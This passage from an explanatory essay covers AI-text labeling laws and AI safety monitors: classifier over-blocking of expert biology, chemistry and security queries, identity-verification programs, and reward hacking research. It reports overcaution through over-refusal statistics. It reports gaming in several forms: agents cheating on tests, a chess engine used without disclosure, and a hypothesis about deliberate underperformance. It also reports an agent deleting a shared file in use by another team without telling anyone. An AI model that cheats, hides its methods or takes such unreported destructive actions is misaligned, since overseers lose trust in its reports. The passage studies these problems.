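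Signatories to the code may restrict watermark tests for plain text to verified experts because the results can mislead. Educational institutions count as experts, so a university could test a student's essay while the student could not. Whoever runs a test can download a signed result with a time stamp and a fingerprint of the text, which would help the student because a fair panel would share it with the other evidence. The result should also state whether it is based on a watermark, a record or something else. But the code gives wrongly flagged writers no way to appeal, and it doesn't cover a university's misconduct decisions.

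Article 50(4) concerns labels that readers can see. Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility, as when a newspaper properly edits an AI draft. The code requires signatories to review well-supported reports of wrong labels and correct breaches without undue delay. It encourages them to set up a channel for such reports but doesn't require it.

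California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 matters much less to writers because it covers images, video and audio, not text. A 2025 amendment moved its start to August 2, 2026. AI providers with more than a million monthly users must put hidden information about the content's origin into it and offer a free tool to detect that information. From 2027, large platforms must also show users any provenance data they find in a file. Providers must collect feedback on their tools, and a photographer could use it to object to a wrong result, but the law doesn't require providers to treat that feedback as an appeal.

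China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, cover text and let platforms label it on much weaker evidence. AI services must add visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. A platform that finds a hidden label must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user declares AI use, it labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, the platform can label a post "suspected" AI-generated when it detects a visible label or other traces of generation.

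Those traces could include the style of the prose, so a careful writer who has never used AI could get a "suspected" label because of a detector's result. The measures set no maximum false positive rate for such labels and no procedure for contesting them. The writer has to use the ordinary complaints process of the platform, which both chose the detector and decides the complaint.

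## Monitors that check AI systems' own output

AI companies also run monitors, programs that examine a model's output, and often the user's request, and flag whatever looks dangerous or dishonest. A monitor doesn't have to work out whether a machine wrote the text, but it could still repeat the detectors' mistake if it treats expert questions or unusually good results as signs of wrongdoing.

### Why expert requests look dangerous

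Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that medical research is hard to tell apart from work on a weapon because the two can require the same knowledge and some of the same steps. In one of its examples, scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In another, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

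Cybersecurity has the same problem. A company may hire a penetration tester to break into its systems before a criminal does, and the tester and the criminal both need a working attack. According to Anthropic, the two differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A chat request doesn't reliably contain either fact. Beginners' questions cause less trouble because the answers are of little use to a capable attacker.

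The suspicion has some basis. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one case and notes that a legitimate scientist could ask many of the same questions.

An essay detector that flags an honest student is wrong about where the text came from. A monitor that blocks a vaccine researcher may classify the content correctly and lack only information about the researcher's purpose. Similarly, a watermark can correctly identify AI-generated text in work that broke no rule.

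### How often monitors block harmless requests

Anthropic's monitors for dangerous requests are called constitutional classifiers. The company writes rules about what its models may and may not help with (college chemistry homework is allowed, for example), generates examples from the rules and trains a classifier on them.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the second version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of live traffic. A first check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate second check, so the first check can raise many false alarms without the user noticing.

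The published rates for harmless requests vary enormously with the material.

| Classifier | Material | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Easier chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| First version | Expert-level chemistry questions | 26.05% |
| Second version | A month of live traffic | 0.05% |
| Claude Fable 5's classifier, June 2026 | 120 academic questions | 36% |

The two chemistry figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The same classifier was about 17 times as likely to block a harmless question when the question was hard. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while resisting attacks equally well, so the paper attributes the high rate mainly to the classifier's limited ability. This suggests that better monitors can block fewer harmless questions from chemists without letting more dangerous requests through.

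A low average can hide a high rate for specialists. Suppose that one query in 1,000 is an expert chemistry question and a monitor blocks 26% of those. The blocks would amount to only 0.026% of all traffic. A chemist would find the model nearly useless, but the company could still truthfully report an overall rate below 0.05%. (The second version may do much better on expert chemistry than the first, so this is an illustration of the arithmetic and not an estimate.)

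Anthropic deliberately accepted far more false positives with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and a company executive told Fortune (2026) that some benign requests would initially be caught. Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model, so the user normally gets a weaker answer instead of none.

The 36% in the table comes from seconds0, a website whose author is unknown, and with 120 questions the margin of error is about nine percentage points. A second result makes the figure more believable. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If the first score covers only the questions the model answered, the safeguards blocked about 40% of all the questions.

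Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August and says this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 3% or from 2% to 0.3%, so the figure doesn't show how often biologists were still blocked. Everyday health questions and clinical work benefited most. The company continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

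Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" for its cybersecurity classifiers, which block some requests that the company knows are likely benign. After a report that researchers had bypassed the safeguards, Anthropic added a stricter classifier, which flagged routine coding and debugging more often. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) recounts an earlier block, in April, when a previous Claude model refused a question about configuration options in git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code.

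One of Fable 5's rules applies to expert-level work. The model may look for software flaws that other widely available models can find, but Anthropic aims to block searches for the very complex ones that typically only top security experts can identify. The difficulty of the work is the reason for the block, because Anthropic fears what an attacker could do with the same result. It does not infer that the user is dishonest.

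Choosing a threshold by the harm of each error explains why AI companies and universities reach opposite answers. If helping one attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking one honest request, a monitor should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of misuse. Most of the people it blocks will then be honest, even when it works as intended. Blocking an honest user is easier to defend than a false misconduct finding, because a weaker answer usually harms the person much less. But the harm is spread unevenly, since a toxicologist may run into the same block every working day while most users never see it.

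### Proving who is asking

When it's unclear from a request whether the work is legitimate, companies can verify the person making it. OpenAI did this with Trusted Access for Cyber, which places fewer restrictions on verified security professionals. The company acknowledged that its monitors might affect legitimate security work while it was still adjusting them. The scheme is now called Daybreak Access and has Blue and Red tiers.

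An individual applicant has to show a government ID and pass bank-style identity checks run by a company called Persona. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update. Members who don't set up hardware-backed passkeys go back to the ordinary level of access. Companies can request access for a whole team. Despite these checks, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that legitimate activity may occasionally be flagged.

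Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analyzing malware. Individuals can apply for it with a photo ID and a description of their work, and may also need a live selfie. Participants must generally let Anthropic retain their data. The second tier covers penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organizations can apply, so an independent tester can't get this tier alone, however skilled. A small testing firm without an established accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. The third tier is for organizations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

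The target waiting time is two days for the first tier and two weeks for the second, although high demand has made the second slower. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Approved users may still find some permitted work blocked.

AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked in the morning and the company approved within three hours. The newsletter suggests that a public record of security work made the difference. Anthropic instantly accepted another researcher, but OpenAI rejected the same person despite a successful Persona identity check. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, this researcher blames a bug and says OpenAI's support staff had no way to escalate the case. Two anecdotes can't show how often either scheme fails, but the second shows that a genuine professional can be left without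 a useful appeal.

Similar schemes exist for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organizations to describe themselves and their intended uses. OpenAI also trained a specialist model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and relies on vetting users as its main safeguard. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs researchers to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

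These schemes resemble the demand that writers prove authorship. In both cases, honest people have to produce evidence because a program can't tell them from dishonest ones. But a security professional proves their identity once, before starting work, and is then blocked less often, while a writer has to prove how each text was written, often after an accusation. Verifying a student's identity wouldn't help, because the university already knows who submitted the essay.

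A verified identity is also weaker evidence of good conduct than drafts are of authorship. A verified employee can still misuse a model, so Anthropic keeps some prohibitions in every tier and monitors participants. But applicants can find out in advance what evidence to prepare, whereas O'Connor Mertens had 11 drafts of her novel and no agreed standard by which a publisher would judge them. Both systems are hardest on people who lack the expected kind of evidence, such as students who draft on paper or security researchers without an employer.

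### When a test score looks too good

Monitors also look for cheating. When developers test AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running programs and changing files), they usually let software score the results. A high score may mean that the agent is very capable, or that it found a shortcut that satisfies the software without doing the job. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives good grounds for suspicion of AI agents. The company tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another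 team was still using and did not report it.

The estimates are imprecise, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Neither the imprecision nor these sales could explain a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%. The results also give no reason to suspect a model merely for being capable, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable public models and cheated least.

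The share of a model's successes that are false depends on how often it succeeds honestly as well as how often it cheats. Suppose an agent cheats its way to a pass in 10 runs out of 100. If it solves another 80 honestly, one pass in nine is false. If it solves only 20 honestly, as it might on harder tasks, one in three is false. An impressive result on a very hard test therefore deserves a closer look, even if the agent cheats no more often there.

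Developers can investigate an AI system's output much more thoroughly than a tutor can a surprising essay, because they can often see every step the system took and run the same task again.

For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, used an AI monitor to read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and compared its results with cases that people had identified by hand. NIST, the US standards agency, had a person confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. Both methods can miss cases, but asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for checking the record of its work. All five models cheated in the British tests, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when testers asked about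 it afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

A tester can also make the record easier to interpret. Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and AI judges potentially unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* builds shortcuts into coding tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one. As with looking up a suspicious citation, anyone can check the result instead of relying on an opinion. This method can't rule out cheating that doesn't use a planted shortcut.

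If a score collapses when the task is repeated without the shortcut, the shortcut produced the score. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra was told that it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess. A chess engine, a program that plays far better than people do, was available on the same computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed using it. When Hoang changed the wording to "your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in one game out of ten and lost nine.

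The high score clearly came from the engine, but it is less clear that Astra knowingly broke a rule. A model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. Hoang wants tests to distinguish a model that misses an unstated rule from one that breaks a stated rule. A commenter replied that an AI system that needs such precise instructions is dangerous anyway. Both are right, because whether the model can play chess and whether it can be trusted with a vague request are different questions. (The engine was still there in the second test. Deleting it would be a cleaner way to measure skill, though it would reveal nothing about how the model treats the rule.)

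A model may score well on a test because it has seen the answers, and testing it on new problems can help reveal this. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. If a model solves 80 of 100 published problems and 78 of 100 new ones, the score probably reflects skill. If it solves only 45 of the new ones, it may have seen many of the old answers, or the new problems may be harder. Running several other models on both sets would help separate these explanations, because harder problems should lower their scores too.

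### Could monitoring reward weaker work?

Suppose a developer subtracts points during training whenever a monitor flags a model's work, and the monitor flags strong work more often than weak work. The model could then earn more by doing worse. In this invented example, a strong solution earns 10 points, a weak one earns 6, and a flag costs 20. If the monitor wrongly flags 30% of strong solutions and 5% of weak ones, the expected rewards are

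strong: 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 4

weak: 6 − 0.05 × 20 = 5

Training would favor the weak solution, although both are honest. In general this happens when

penalty × (flag rate for strong work − flag rate for weak work) > extra reward for strong work

If the monitor flagged only 10% of strong solutions, they would earn 8 points on average and the problem would disappear. It would also disappear if the developer investigated each flag, cleared the honest work, and subtracted points only for confirmed cheating.

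Choosing which version to release can have a similar effect without any model learning to hide anything. A developer might train two equally honest versions, see the monitor flag the more capable one more often, and release the other. The released version would really be weaker, whereas a model that learned to hold back during training might keep the ability and show it only when nobody was penalizing it, which would make tests of its ability misleading.

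Some evidence supports parts of this argument. The first constitutional classifier wrongly blocked hard chemistry questions far more often than easy ones, so a monitor's false positives can rise with difficulty. Safeguards can also make a model look less able. Fable 5 scored lower on science because a separate classifier stopped its answers, not because the model had learned to give worse ones. Faisal also mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. So what a model learns to do for reward can spread beyond the original task, though that research was about cheating, not deliberate underperformance.

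These findings suggest but don't show that a model could seem less able because strong work attracts flags. The assumption that developers penalize raw flags in training is also an inference, since they can block a live request without training the model on the result. People sometimes worsen their prose to avoid suspicion, but they know about the detector and fear the consequences, so their behavior is weak evidence about a training process.

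In a direct experiment, researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, penalizing one for every flag and the other only for cheating that a reviewer had confirmed. They would then give both copies fresh problems with no penalty for flags, and compare the results with each copy's performance under monitoring. If the first copy did worse only while the penalty applied, it would have learned to hold back. If it did worse in both conditions, the training had probably reduced its ability.
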